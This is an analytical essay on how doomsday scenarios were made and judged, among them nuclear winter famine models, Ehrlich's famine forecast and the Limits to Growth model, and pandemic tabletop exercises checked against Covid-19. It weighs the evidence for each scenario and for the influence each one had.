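In 2022 Xia and colleagues combined models of climate, crops and fisheries to estimate how many people would lack food two years after a nuclear war. In their smallest scenario, a war between India and Pakistan with 100 weapons of about the Hiroshima size, about 255 million people would not have enough food. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes of extinction, cites their estimates that a larger war between India and Pakistan would kill more than 2 billion people, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Billions would survive even the war between Russia and the United States, and according to the review, nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

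Xia and colleagues assumed that international food trade stops and that people eat part of the grain now fed to animals. In their model, farmers do not switch to hardier crops or build greenhouses, and nobody produces new kinds of food. The largest war they modeled involves about 4,400 weapons, more than twice the number in the National Academies committee's largest case. The death tolls are best read as estimates of how many people could die if this much soot rose and people responded this little.

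The assumption about trade is particularly important because fewer people would die in some importing countries if exporters kept selling food. But a government facing shortages at home might well ban exports, and climate models can't predict whether it would.

Boyd and Wilson compared island countries as possible refuges and found Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu among the most resilient. The surrounding seas would moderate the cold, and some of these countries grow far more food than their people eat. But an island with enough land can still lack the fuel, fertiliser or machine parts to farm it.

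New Zealand has farming resources but is not fully prepared to feed its people after a nuclear war. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* calculated which hardy crops could feed the whole country from the least land after a war in the Northern Hemisphere, and found that wheat and carrots were the best combination. At current production, however, frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of the population's needs even without a nuclear winter, and 71% short in a severe one. These figures assume that all trade has ended. They exclude food awaiting export, much of it milk powder and frozen meat, because it would last only a short time. Planting more of these crops before a war or continuing to raise animals on grass could reduce the shortfall.

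Other researchers look for foods that need little sunlight, such as seaweed, sugar made from wood and protein that bacteria produce from natural gas. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* sets out balanced diets from such foods for use after a war that puts 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, the same amount as in Xia's worst case. These diets depend on working factories, energy supplies and trade, all of which the study lists as major uncertainties.

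The famine and emergency-food studies make nearly opposite assumptions about how people would behave, and neither can show how they actually would. Together they are more useful than a death toll alone, because they identify steps a government could take before a war, such as storing seed or testing whether a factory can switch to making food.

### What viewers took from The Day After

The scientists presented nuclear winter at a conference in Washington on 31 October and 1 November 1983, nearly two months before their paper appeared. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), lucky timing helped them get attention, because American forces had just invaded Grenada and reporters who could not cover the invasion freely had come home short of news.

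ABC broadcast *The Day After* on 20 November. The film follows ordinary people around Kansas City before and after a nuclear attack, and shows burns, radiation sickness and the breakdown of order. A closing caption said that a real attack would probably be worse and expressed the hope that the film would inspire nations to prevent one. In a televised discussion straight afterwards, Sagan described the cold and darkness of a nuclear winter, which the film had left out.

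As a fear appeal, *The Day After* presented a strong threat but gave viewers little they could do about it. Sagan had already noticed this problem, writing that most people put nuclear war out of their minds because there seems to be nothing they can do.

The psychologists Schofield and Pavelchak and the political scientists Feldman and Sigelman questioned people before and after the broadcast. Both pairs broadly found that the film made nuclear war more prominent in viewers' minds but did not cause the large shift in political opinion that its supporters had hoped for and its critics had feared.

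Questioning the same people before and after a film is better than asking viewers afterwards whether it changed them, since people judge that poorly, but the method still has limits. Viewers chose to watch, and may already have been more worried than people who didn't. Weeks of publicity had also reached both groups, so some opinions could have changed before the first interview. Most Americans already supported a freeze on nuclear weapons, which left the film less room to persuade them. And a survey soon after a broadcast can't detect an effect that takes years to appear, or one on a few powerful viewers.

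### Did the images lead to arms control?

*Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scientists should study the worst outcomes of climate change partly because knowing about them can make people act. It gives the example of nuclear winter, which it says "galvanized public concern and nuclear disarmament efforts".

The best evidence for an effect on leaders is their own statements. President Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After* before the public did and wrote in his diary on 10 October 1983 that it left him "greatly depressed". In a 1985 newspaper interview he mentioned nuclear winter and compared it with the summer that a volcano had spoiled. Mikhail Gorbachev, the last Soviet leader, said in 2000 that the scientists' models had been a great stimulus to act. In December 1987 the two men signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres.

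These statements show that both men knew of the danger and wanted others to know it had moved them, but not that either would have acted differently without the film or the model. Gorbachev was looking back after many years, when he had reason to describe his decisions as moral ones. Reagan's diary entry is better evidence because he wrote it at the time, but he concluded in it that the United States needed a deterrent and had to make sure there was never a nuclear war.

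The dates also weaken the claim. Reagan had proposed abolishing the missiles in November 1981, two years before the film, and by April 1982 he was saying that nobody could win a nuclear war or should ever fight one. A mass movement for a nuclear freeze was also under way before the broadcast. In the days after it, the United States began deploying new missiles in West Germany and the Soviet Union walked out of the talks about them. The world's stockpile of nuclear weapons kept growing until 1986.

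Other causes explain much of the change that followed. Gorbachev inherited a weak economy in 1985 and wanted to spend less on weapons. A NATO exercise in November 1983 had alarmed some Soviet officials, and reports of their fear troubled Reagan. Each of these could have made a treaty more likely even without the nuclear winter scenario, although the images may have made it easier for both leaders to defend a treaty at home.

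The effect on institutions is easier to trace. Congress held hearings on nuclear winter and ordered the Department of Defense to assess it. In its 1985 reply, the department said the possible climate effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war. It rejected the idea that fear of a nuclear winter would deter Soviet leaders, and insisted that the United States could not relax its deterrent. Sagan had used the same science to argue for deep cuts in nuclear arsenals. Scouras and colleagues think official interest then faded mainly because the Cold War ended, but also because the proposed policies were impractical, the science was hard to settle, and scientists had mixed it with politics.

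According to *Extinction of the human species*, the world's arsenals fell from a peak of more than 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,500. But the United States and Russia each still have more than 5,000, and Sagan's very rough threshold was a few hundred explosions over cities.

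## The famine and overshoot scenarios of 1968 to 1972

In 1968 the American biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would soon starve. His forecast gave dates, and it failed within twenty years. In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published the results of a computer model of how long population and industry could keep growing. The team described several futures under different assumptions, with turning points that mostly lay in the twenty-first century, so their work needs a different test. Even so, critics often treat the two works as one mistake. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, for example, begins with a list of failed predictions of doom that includes both overpopulation and resource depletion.

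### Ehrlich's forecast

Ehrlich (1968) declared in *The Population Bomb* that the battle to feed humanity was over. He wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s and 1980s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world death rate. In a 1971 revision he wrote that at least ten million people, most of them children, would starve in each year of the 1970s. Ehrlich offered the book's three invented scenarios only as possibilities, but he stated the famine as a fact.

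Ehrlich's argument started from simple arithmetic. If a population has 30 births and 10 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, it grows by 2% a year. It then doubles in about 35 years, because the added people have children too. A poor country would have to double its food supply in that time just to keep its people as badly fed as before. To show that such growth can't last, Ehrlich extended it for 900 years, an assumption he himself called absurd, and arrived at 60 million billion people, or about 100 for each square yard of the Earth's surface. The calculation shows that growth must end at some time, but not that it will end soon or in famine. To predict famine soon, Ehrlich also had to assume that neither harvests nor family sizes would change fast enough to prevent it.

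He was roughly right about population growth. The world had about 3.5 billion people in 1968 and reached 7 billion in 2011, after 43 years instead of the 35 he expected. His other expectations were much less accurate. In the table below, the figures for deaths and calories come from an encyclopedia article also titled *The Population Bomb*, and those for births come from The Christian Science Monitor's *'Birth dearth' worries pale in comparison to overpopulation* (2008).

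| What Ehrlich expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions starve in the 1970s and 1980s | Famines killed several million people |
| The world death rate rises substantially | It fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90 |
| Food production in poor countries falls further behind population | Calories per person worldwide rose by 24% while the population more than doubled |
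| Most poor countries show no sign of moving to low population growth | Births per mother fell from 6 in 1972 to about 2.9 in 2008 |

The newspaper gives its birth figures for the whole world, but they fit developing countries better, since the world average was already below 5 in 1972. The trend has the same direction for both, and the world's population growth rate had peaked during the 1960s.

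Ehrlich suggested in 2009 that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger after all. Nobody can check this exactly, because the United Nations keeps no official count of such deaths. A total that large has to include children who died of ordinary infections because they were underfed, and they belong in an account of hunger. But it covers about forty years, twice the period of the original forecast, and the deaths came from an old problem that was slowly shrinking, whereas Ehrlich had predicted a new disaster that would push up the death rate.

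### The harvests he did not expect

The adaptation Ehrlich underestimated had already begun. In 1966 India bought 18,000 tonnes of seed from Mexico for new wheat varieties that the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug and his colleagues had developed. Traditional wheat grows tall and falls over when heavily fertilised. The new plants had short, stiff stalks that could carry heavier heads of grain. Indian farmers planted the new wheat on irrigated land, and the government encouraged them by promising to buy grain at a fixed price. India harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and about 20 million in 1970. People later called this change, and a similar one in rice, the green revolution.

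Ehrlich mentioned programmes to grow more food, but he thought they could provide only "a stay of execution" unless governments also controlled population. He may yet be right that yields can't rise for ever, and in Punjab, where the new wheat did best, farmers have drawn down the groundwater. But he badly underestimated how long the new crops would postpone famine. He also thought of parents in poor countries mainly as a source of further population growth, although within a generation most were choosing to have fewer children.

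A famine can happen even while the average food supply per person is rising. The economist Amartya Sen studied the 1974 famine in Bangladesh, which may have killed more than a million people, and found that the country had more food per person that year than in the years just before or after. Floods had put farm labourers out of work while the price of rice was rising, so families starved because they could not afford the food on sale. Drought ruined harvests in Ethiopia, where a famine killed at least 400,000 people between 1983 and 1985, but the government also kept relief from areas held by the rebels it was fighting. Nobody could have predicted who would die in either country from population and grain totals alone.

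Ehrlich saw part of this inequality. He expected poor countries to starve while rich ones suffered mainly from pollution, and he blamed Americans for consuming too much. Yet his first chapter opens with a frightening taxi ride through a crowded Delhi slum, when he says he came to feel the population explosion. Delhi then had about 3 million people, far fewer than New York, so the conditions he saw had at least as much to do with poverty as with population size.

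### How the Limits to Growth model works

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, was a report for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, officials and business people. The MIT team built a model called World3 and used it to produce twelve scenarios for 1900 to 2100, which they insisted were not predictions.

World3 connects population, capital, agriculture, non-renewable resources and pollution. *Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) identifies two feedback loops that make the model grow exponentially. A larger population has more children, who have children of their own 15 to 30 years later. Investment builds factories, and their output pays for more investment. Other links slow growth, because farmland is limited, industry uses up resources, and pollution damages health and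 crops. Some of these effects are delayed. In the standard settings, pollution takes 20 years to cause harm, so industry can overshoot, growing well past a sustainable level before anyone feels the consequences.

In the standard run, people carry on as they did in the twentieth century. Herrington (2021), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, explains how this leads to collapse. As the richest ores and fuels run out, mining companies need more and more equipment to extract what is left, which leaves less capital for farms, hospitals, schools and new factories. Industrial output falls, food and services follow, and eventually the population shrinks. If the modellers double the resources, growth lasts longer but pollution causes a collapse instead.

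In the stabilised run, technology improves quickly, and people choose small families, have perfect birth control, limit industrial output and put health and education first. Population and welfare then level off. In the 1972 book's simulations, these policies start in 1975, and waiting until 2000 is too late. But in the team's 2004 update, the stabilised run starts them in 2002 and still avoids collapse. The team had revised the model and assumed faster technical progress, so the difference doesn't necessarily reflect a mistake, but it does show how much the deadline depended on the model's settings.

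Herrington shows that the book said only that growth would stop before 2100 if nothing changed, although many people have claimed it predicted the exhaustion of resources by 1990. Economists made the better objection that World3 had no price mechanism. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and companies use less of it, find more or switch to something else. Herrington replies that some of the scenarios assumed very fast technical progress and still ended in decline, and that governments subsidise fossil fuels when they should be taxing them. This is a fair answer on pollution, which often has no price, but a weaker one on metals and fuels. Randers later admitted that fossil fuels had turned out more plentiful than the standard run assumed, and he came to expect pollution, especially greenhouse gases, to end growth.

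The model also treats humanity as a single population with average food and income, so it can't show a famine like the one in Bangladesh, or one country recovering while another collapses. Nebel and colleagues think regional differences are too large to average in this way, and they point to a newer model, Earth4All, that includes regions and social inequality.

### Why a good match proves little so far

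Herrington compared four scenarios from the 2004 version of World3 with data on ten variables, such as food per person, death rates and pollution. For each variable, she recorded which scenario fitted the data best, and counted a tie for each of the tied scenarios. For two variables, no scenario met her standard. The table gives the totals from the manuscript she submitted to the journal.

| Scenario | Result in the model | Times it fitted best |
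|---|---|---|
| Standard run | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 |
| Twice the resources | Collapse from pollution | 6 |
| Very fast technical progress | Decline without collapse | 7 |
| Stabilised world | No decline | 3 |

The scenario that fitted the data most often contains no collapse, so a match with the 1972 model does not necessarily point to one. Herrington calls her findings inconclusive on whether collapse will occur. The two leading scenarios hardly differ before 2020, and in several cases a small difference in the latest rate of change decided which one fitted best. A few more years of data could change their ranking.

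Two models of a fishery might both have the catch growing by 3% a year until 2030, then crashing in one and levelling off in the other. Records up to 2029 would fit both perfectly, so they couldn't show which model was better. World3's scenarios are in much the same position. A match with data up to 2020 is evidence against forecasts that growth would stop earlier, and in that respect the MIT team did better than Ehrlich. But it can't show that the mechanism of collapse is real, because by 2020 that mechanism has barely begun to operate in the model.

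Nebel and colleagues varied 35 of the model's settings over repeated runs and kept the values that brought it closest to eight series of data from the past 50 years. This reduced the total error by 18% compared with the standard run. The adjusted model again predicted a collapse caused by resource depletion, at some time between 2024 and 2030.

A model can fit the data better without being more realistic. In the adjusted version, the share of working-age people in the labour force rises from 75% to 102%, which is impossible, and the delay before pollution does harm grows from 20 years to more than a century. The adjusted version also fits the data on food and human welfare worse than the standard run does, even though food shortage is central to the collapse. Nebel and colleagues warn that nobody should rely on the model's timing, because resources and pollution, the two possible causes of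 collapse, are the hardest parts to compare with real data. They also say that the model's equations hold only for the rising part of the curve, since people would reorganise their economies during a collapse.

They nevertheless take recent falls in education and human development as signs of a turning point. Those falls coincided with the Covid-19 pandemic, a kind of event they say World3 can't reproduce. The United Nations' measure of human development has since recovered, and the world's population is still growing nearly three years into the period they gave for the collapse.

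### The wager over metals

The argument about prices led to a bet. The economist Julian Simon believed that people respond to scarcity by inventing substitutes, so that raw materials become cheaper in the long run. In 1980 he invited anyone who disagreed to bet against him and choose the materials and the date. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. On paper they bought $200 worth of each, $1,000 in all. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after allowing for inflation, and Ehrlich's side would pay it if they cost less.

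World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. They had lost more than half their value, so in October 1990 Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

But Simon had picked a good moment. Metal prices were high in 1980 after a decade of shortages and inflation. A recession then cut demand, and in 1985 an international agreement that had propped up the price of tin collapsed. If the two men had bet on the years from 2000 to 2010, when China was buying huge quantities of metal, Ehrlich would have won easily. The economists Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski tested ten-year periods going back to 1900 and found that Ehrlich would have won most of them.

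So the result is weak evidence about long-run scarcity and almost no evidence about famine, since the price of tungsten doesn't show whether farm labourers can afford rice. The bet was still a useful exercise, and an early example of the bets that Tetlock and colleagues propose for rival schools of thought. In 1995 Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends such as global temperature and cropland per person. Each side preferred the measures on which it expected to win, and Simon declined because he wanted to bet directly on human welfare, for example on life expectancy.

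### What governments did with the alarm

According to The Conversation, Ehrlich's book had sold more than 2 million copies by 1971, and he appeared over 20 times on *The Tonight Show*, an American television programme. He became the first president of Zero Population Growth, a campaign group. In the book he called for population control in the United States, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". In a later chapter he wrote that Americans should have pressed India to go ahead with a proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, and called this coercion in a good cause.

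India did use compulsion, though not because of Ehrlich alone. In June 1975 the prime minister, Indira Gandhi, declared a state of emergency after a court ruled against her election. Her son Sanjay made sterilisation one of his main causes. State governments set quotas, and officials who missed them could lose pay or promotion. In many places people needed a sterilisation certificate to get a ration card, a licence or a loan, and in some places the police rounded up men to be sterilised. An official inquiry, the Shah Commission, counted about 2.6 million sterilisations in the first financial year of the campaign and 8.1 million in the second, when the target was 4.3 million. It also recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations and hundreds of complaints that officials had sterilised unmarried people.

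About three-quarters of the operations in the second year were vasectomies. Poor men were the easiest to coerce because they depended most on the state for food, work and housing. Low-caste villagers, slum dwellers and, in some districts, Muslims suffered most. Voters removed Gandhi's government in March 1977, and the number of sterilisations fell below one million in the following year. Later governments turned mainly to sterilising women.

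India had started a national family planning programme in 1952, long before Ehrlich's book, and was setting targets by the mid-1960s. Fear of overpopulation was common among Indian officials and foreign donors before and after the emergency, but coercion on this scale occurred only during it. The suspension of democracy therefore explains the coercion better than any scenario does. Fear of overpopulation still made the campaign easier to defend. The World Bank helped pay for India's programme, and its president, Robert McNamara, praised the government's efforts when he visited in late 1976. Writers who described famine as certain and compulsion as an acceptable remedy deserve some blame for this tolerance of coercion.

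*The Limits to Growth* may have had a more direct effect in China. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh traces part of the case for the one-child policy to Song Jian, a missile scientist who in the 1970s met European researchers influenced by the Club of Rome and used similar methods to project China's population a century ahead. Other scholars think China's leaders had already decided on strict limits and welcomed his calculations as support. Fertility had already dropped before the policy began, from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three by the late 1970s.

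Ehrlich's own later account also suggests that the coercion was unnecessary. In 2008 he told The Christian Science Monitor that birth rates had fallen because of education (especially for women), new jobs for women, better access to contraception and the rising cost of large families. Governments can encourage all of these without forcing anyone to have an operation.

### Did the warning prevent the famine?

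When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the people who warned of it can always say that their warning prevented it, and some warnings do. According to a summary of the book on PaperBackSwap, a book-swapping site, Ehrlich admitted that he had underestimated the green revolution but said falling birth rates had also helped avert famine.

Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) is unlikely to have averted famine in the 1970s. If its readers had immediately cut world population growth from 2% a year to 1.5%, the population would have grown from 3.5 billion in 1968 to about 4.06 billion in 1978, instead of 4.27 billion. That is only 5% fewer people, and the missing ones would all have been small children, who eat little. Birth control works too slowly to stop a famine expected within a few years. Larger harvests can stop one, but India had ordered its new seed two years before the book was published.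 Earlier warnings are more likely to have helped. In a 1959 report, the Ford Foundation, an American charity, had warned India's government that it faced a food crisis and advised it to concentrate on raising yields.

Ehrlich's wording is an even greater problem for this defence. He had written that the famine would come no matter what crash programmes anyone began, so he couldn't later claim to have prevented it.

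To tell a prevented disaster from a false alarm, investigators need evidence that people acted because of the warning, and that they did enough, early enough, to change the outcome. They can also look at places where nobody acted. In the 1980s, scientists warned that certain industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987, governments agreed to phase the gases out, and measurements later showed their concentration in the air falling as chemists had expected, which is good evidence of prevention. Before 2000, programmers warned that computers would fail because they stored years as two digits. Some countries spent far less than others on repairs and had few serious failures, which suggests that at least part of the alarm was exaggerated.

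A warning is easier to judge later if the person giving it states beforehand which actions would change the outcome, and by how much. The MIT team did this by publishing a run for each set of policies, so later readers can see which conditions the world met. Herrington found that the stabilised run fitted the data least often, and Nebel and colleagues write that people largely ignored the 1972 warnings. If growth ends gently without the stabilised run's policies, the MIT team can't say that the world took their advice, and the economists who trusted prices and technology will have the better explanation.

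## Pandemic exercises and Covid-19

Pandemic planners have been able to compare their scenarios with a real pandemic, whereas no nuclear war has tested the nuclear winter models. Planners often use tabletop exercises, in which people play the leaders in an invented crisis, receive news of it in stages and make decisions as it gets worse. A research centre at Johns Hopkins University in the United States helped run three about epidemics: Dark Winter in 2001, Clade X in 2018 and Event 201 in 2019. About ten weeks after Event 201, doctors in Wuhan, China, identified a cluster of pneumonia cases that turned out to be Covid-19.

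The worst of the three imaginary diseases kills 150 million people, about 2% of humanity, far short of extinction (RAND researchers later examined whether a disease could cause that). But the exercises had the same purpose as many apocalyptic scenarios. In *Unprepared*, the anthropologist Andrew Lakoff describes Dark Winter as a teaching tool that biodefence advocates hoped would convince officials of a threat that had never occurred and whose likelihood was almost impossible to assess.

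### Three imaginary epidemics

In June 2001, twelve current and former senior officials played members of the National Security Council in an exercise at Andrews Air Force Base near Washington. Former senator Sam Nunn was the president, and Frank Keating, the governor of Oklahoma, played himself. *Dark Winter* (2001), the script by the Johns Hopkins Center for Civilian Biodefense, covers three meetings set in December 2002. At the first, the players learn of 20 smallpox cases in Oklahoma City and suspected cases in two other states. Smallpox no longer exists in nature, so somebody must have released it. Iraqi troops are also gathering near Kuwait.

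In the simulated smallpox attack, the country had 12 million doses of vaccine. Vaccinating only patients' contacts and key workers would leave 8.9 million doses, after setting aside a reserve for the armed forces. Vaccinating the three affected cities and sending doses to every state would leave 1.4 million. According to CIDRAP News' *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* (2002), the players chose to concentrate on contacts and key workers. In the next stage, political pressure forced the government to distribute the vaccine more widely, and by day 13 none was left. The players then had to consider isolating people by force and restricting travel between states.

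| Exercise | Players | Disease | Main decisions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Winter, 2001 | 12 current and former officials | Smallpox, released in three shopping malls | Who gets the vaccine, whom to isolate, whether to send troops to the Gulf | 1,000 by day 13, and 1 million in the worst case |
| Clade X, 2018 | 10 people prominent in security or epidemic response | An engineered virus | Who leads the response, who gets any vaccine first | 150 million |
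| Event 201, 2019 | 15 leaders from business, government and public health | A new coronavirus | How to protect trade, travel and the economy | 65 million |

In Clade X, a fringe group that wants to reduce the human population builds a virus by combining a common respiratory virus with parts of the deadly Nipah virus. According to a briefing by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the biodefence centre's later name, about half the people infected need hospital care and a fifth of those die. At that rate, the scenario's 150 million deaths imply about 1.5 billion infections. The centre's summary of its policy advice (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2018) puts those deaths within a year, but HeraldNet's *This mock pandemic killed 150 million people* attributes them to 20 months without a vaccine.

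The World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation co-hosted Event 201. According to Diplomatic Courier's *A global health crisis in four parts*, the players debated which trade routes to subsidise and how far to limit travel in the scenario's first months, when projections were for 30 million cases and 3 million deaths. The organisers' text, reposted as *The Event 201 scenario*, stops after 18 months, when the disease has begun to slow because fewer people are left to infect.

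### How fast smallpox spreads

Dark Winter's figure of a million deaths depends heavily on one assumption. The designers supposed that the attack infected 3,000 people and that each patient infected ten more. Each round of infection takes about 17 days, so the number of cases grows like this:

3,000 → 30,000 → 300,000 → 3,000,000

About a third of the patients die. Since the calculation multiplies by the rate of spread three times, halving the rate cuts the last figure to an eighth.

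Many scientists thought ten infections per patient was far too high. J. Michael Lane, who had directed the smallpox eradication programme at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), said in Scientific American's *Uncertain Threat* that a patient rarely infected more than two or three people. Patients become infectious only when they have symptoms, and by then most feel too ill to leave their beds. Two years before the exercise, the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) had noted that in countries where smallpox was not always present, it spread mainly to close family, even if many people were unvaccinated.

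Two studies published later in 2001 also gave lower rates. In *Modeling potential responses to smallpox as a bioterrorist weapon*, the CDC modellers Meltzer, Damon and colleagues (2001) used a rate of three and considered even that higher than most historical averages. The British researchers Raymond Gani and Steve Leach, whose paper was covered in CIDRAP News' *Early in a smallpox outbreak, each patient could infect 10 to 12* (2001), estimated four to six. The table repeats Dark Winter's calculation with these rates.

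| People each patient infects | Cases in the fourth round | Deaths, at one in three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (Dark Winter) | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 (middle of Gani and Leach's range) | 375,000 | 125,000 |
| 3 (Meltzer and colleagues) | 81,000 | 27,000 |

The designers had some evidence for their figure, which they took from European outbreaks between 1958 and 1973, some of them very bad. In 1970 a man with smallpox and an unusual cough infected people throughout a hospital in Meschede, Germany, including a visitor who had only stepped into the lobby. Gani and Leach also thought that the rate might briefly reach 10 to 12 before doctors recognised the disease. A rate of 10 is therefore defensible for the first round of infections, but much less so for later rounds, when the country knows about the outbreak and hospitals are isolating patients.

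The designers meant the million deaths as a worst case in which no more vaccine arrived and nobody could take broad measures to contain the disease, and the script describes the numbers as "highly speculative". But the players saw a slide stating that one case had historically infected 13 to 20 others, more than the designers themselves assumed. Donald Rumsfeld, then the defence secretary, referred to the scenario several times. The worst figure was easier to remember than its conditions, as with the coldest temperatures in the first nuclear winter study.

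In the CDC model, if nobody responds to the attack and each patient infects three others, 1,000 initial infections lead to 77 trillion cases within a year. That is more than 10,000 times the number of people on Earth, because the model has no limit on how many people can be infected. Meltzer and colleagues knew this was unrealistic and used the model to compare responses. If the attack infected 100 people, isolating a quarter of the patients each day and cutting transmission by a third through vaccination would hold the outbreak to about 4,200 cases.

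### What Washington did after Dark Winter

Few people paid attention to the exercise until the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax letters that followed within weeks, killing five people. Vice President Dick Cheney watched the tapes of Dark Winter and asked for a briefing, according to Pitt Med, the University of Pittsburgh's medical magazine.

Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from well under $1 billion in 2001 to about $4 billion in 2002. Before the exercise, the government had ordered 40 million doses of smallpox vaccine, an amount Meltzer and colleagues judged adequate. By March 2002 it had a contract for 209 million. It also planned to vaccinate up to 10.5 million people in phases, but only about 40,000 health workers volunteered, close to the number of first responders Lane had wanted to vaccinate.

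It is hard to say how much of this was due to Dark Winter. The anthrax letters alone would probably have led Congress to spend more. Cheney's chief of staff, Lewis Libby, called the briefing dramatic but added that "we were well on this road already" (quoted in Jeremy Scahill's *Germ boys and yes men*). The exercise may have had more influence on which disease officials worried about than on how much they spent. A stockpile of smallpox vaccine did not help against a coronavirus, but biodefence money also paid for a newer smallpox vaccine that health workers used in 2022 against mpox, a related disease.

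Clade X had less visible influence. HeraldNet reports that a week before the exercise, the White House official responsible for pandemics left and the national security adviser disbanded the official's team. The players concluded that someone the president listens to should lead the response, but the White House did not restore the team before Covid-19 began. Event 201 took place too late to change anyone's preparations for Covid-19.

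### What the exercises foresaw and missed

| Subject | In the exercises | In the Covid-19 pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Type of disease | Event 201: a new coronavirus that spreads through the air | Much the same |
| Hospitals | Dark Winter: too few staff, masks and isolation rooms | Severe shortages in many countries |
| Government | Dark Winter: states and Washington quarrel over supplies and borders | US states bid against one another for equipment |
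| False information | Dark Winter: fake cures online and hatred of ethnic groups | Both were common |
| Restrictions | Dark Winter: closed schools and limits on travel | Many governments ordered whole populations to stay at home |
| Vaccine | Clade X and Event 201: none by the end of the scenario | The first mass vaccinations began in December 2020 |
| Demand for vaccine | Dark Winter: crowds riot to get it | Shortages at first, then millions refused it |
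| Deaths | Event 201: 65 million in 18 months | About 15 million in 2020 and 2021, by the World Health Organization's estimate |

Coronaviruses had already caused deadly outbreaks of SARS in 2003 and MERS from 2012, so the match in the type of disease is not very remarkable. Detailed stories also contain so many events that some are bound to resemble whatever happens next. The predictions about hospitals and government are more impressive because they describe weaknesses that officials could have fixed regardless of the disease.

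The largest error about the response was the assumption that there would be no vaccine. Eric Toner, who worked on Event 201, called this utterly realistic in a news story that LittleSis' *Event 201* reproduces. That was a fair judgement in 2019, since no one had developed a vaccine against a new virus in less than about four years. Yet companies produced several Covid-19 vaccines within a year, helped by earlier research on coronaviruses and by governments that paid for doses before knowing whether they would work. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccines prevented at least 14 million deaths in their first year. Event 201's death toll was too high mainly because its imaginary virus was much deadlier than the real one, but a scenario with no vaccine would have overestimated deaths even if its virus had been only as deadly as Covid-19.

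### The country that ranked first

Six days after Event 201, the Johns Hopkins centre and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, published the first Global Health Security Index. It gave 195 countries scores out of 100, based largely on whether they had suitable laws, plans, laboratories and other capacities. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. New Zealand came 35th with 54.

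The United States later reported more Covid-19 deaths than any other country, over a million in all. In New Zealand, which closed its border and eliminated its first outbreak, fewer people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have been expected without a pandemic. New Zealand had the advantage of being a remote island, but the two results still reflect poorly on the ranking.

Bollyky and colleagues studied 177 countries and found no clear connection between preparedness scores and infection or death rates, but they found that infections were lower where people trusted their government and one another. Ledesma and colleagues later corrected for unreported deaths and the age of each population, and found that higher-scoring countries tended to have fewer excess deaths, with the United States as an exception. Some of them worked for the organisations behind the index, so they had an interest in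 the result. Both corrections are still sensible, because poor countries have younger populations and record a smaller share of their deaths, which makes them look more successful than they were.

The index may therefore measure something real, but it could not predict whether leaders would use the capacities their country had. The United States ranked 175th on access to health care, a warning sign that the overall ranking obscured.

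### Britain's single worst case

Britain's high ranking matched its officials' belief that the country was well prepared. But *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concluded that the country was ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency and had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". Its only pandemic strategy, from 2011, dealt with influenza, and the government virtually abandoned it in 2020.

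British planners used a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each danger. In the government's 2017 risk register, an influenza pandemic could kill up to 750,000 people and a new infectious disease up to 100. Covid-19 killed more than 230,000 people in the UK. The planners had considered a pandemic this deadly, but only one caused by influenza.

The choice of scenario also affected what planners prepared to do. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations in England, summarises the Inquiry's criticism that plans dealt with the effects of a disease instead of preventing its spread. Planners who assume that an epidemic can't be stopped will prepare to manage illness and deaths, and have little reason to build a system for testing people and tracing their contacts. The UK rehearsed an outbreak of the MERS coronavirus in 2016, but *UK Government 'failed' public leading to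 more deaths, Covid-19 inquiry finds* (2024) quotes the finding that no exercise had covered mass testing, mass contact tracing or lockdowns.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. This is good advice, but the UK's influenza plan doesn't account for everything that went wrong there. New Zealand's plan was also written for influenza, yet its government changed course within weeks.

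### Who died of Covid-19

Hallett found that British planners had also paid too little attention to existing inequality and poor health, which had a large effect on who died.

- **Age:** Levin and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the virus killed about 0.01% of infected people aged 25, 1.4% of those aged 65 and 15% of those aged 85. An 85-year-old was therefore about 1,500 times as likely to die as a 25-year-old.
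- **Poverty:** Between March and May 2020, the death rate in the most deprived areas of England was 128 per 100,000 people, compared with 59 in the least deprived, after allowing for age. These figures from the Office for National Statistics describe areas, not the incomes of individuals.
- **Ethnicity:** In England and Wales up to mid-May 2020, the office found 256 deaths per 100,000 among Black men and 87 among White men, again allowing for age. Allowing also for region, deprivation, household and health reduced the gap, but Black men were still about twice as likely to die.

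The ethnic pattern changed in the second wave, when people of Bangladeshi background had the highest death rates in England. This suggests that jobs, housing and household size mattered more than any fixed biological difference.

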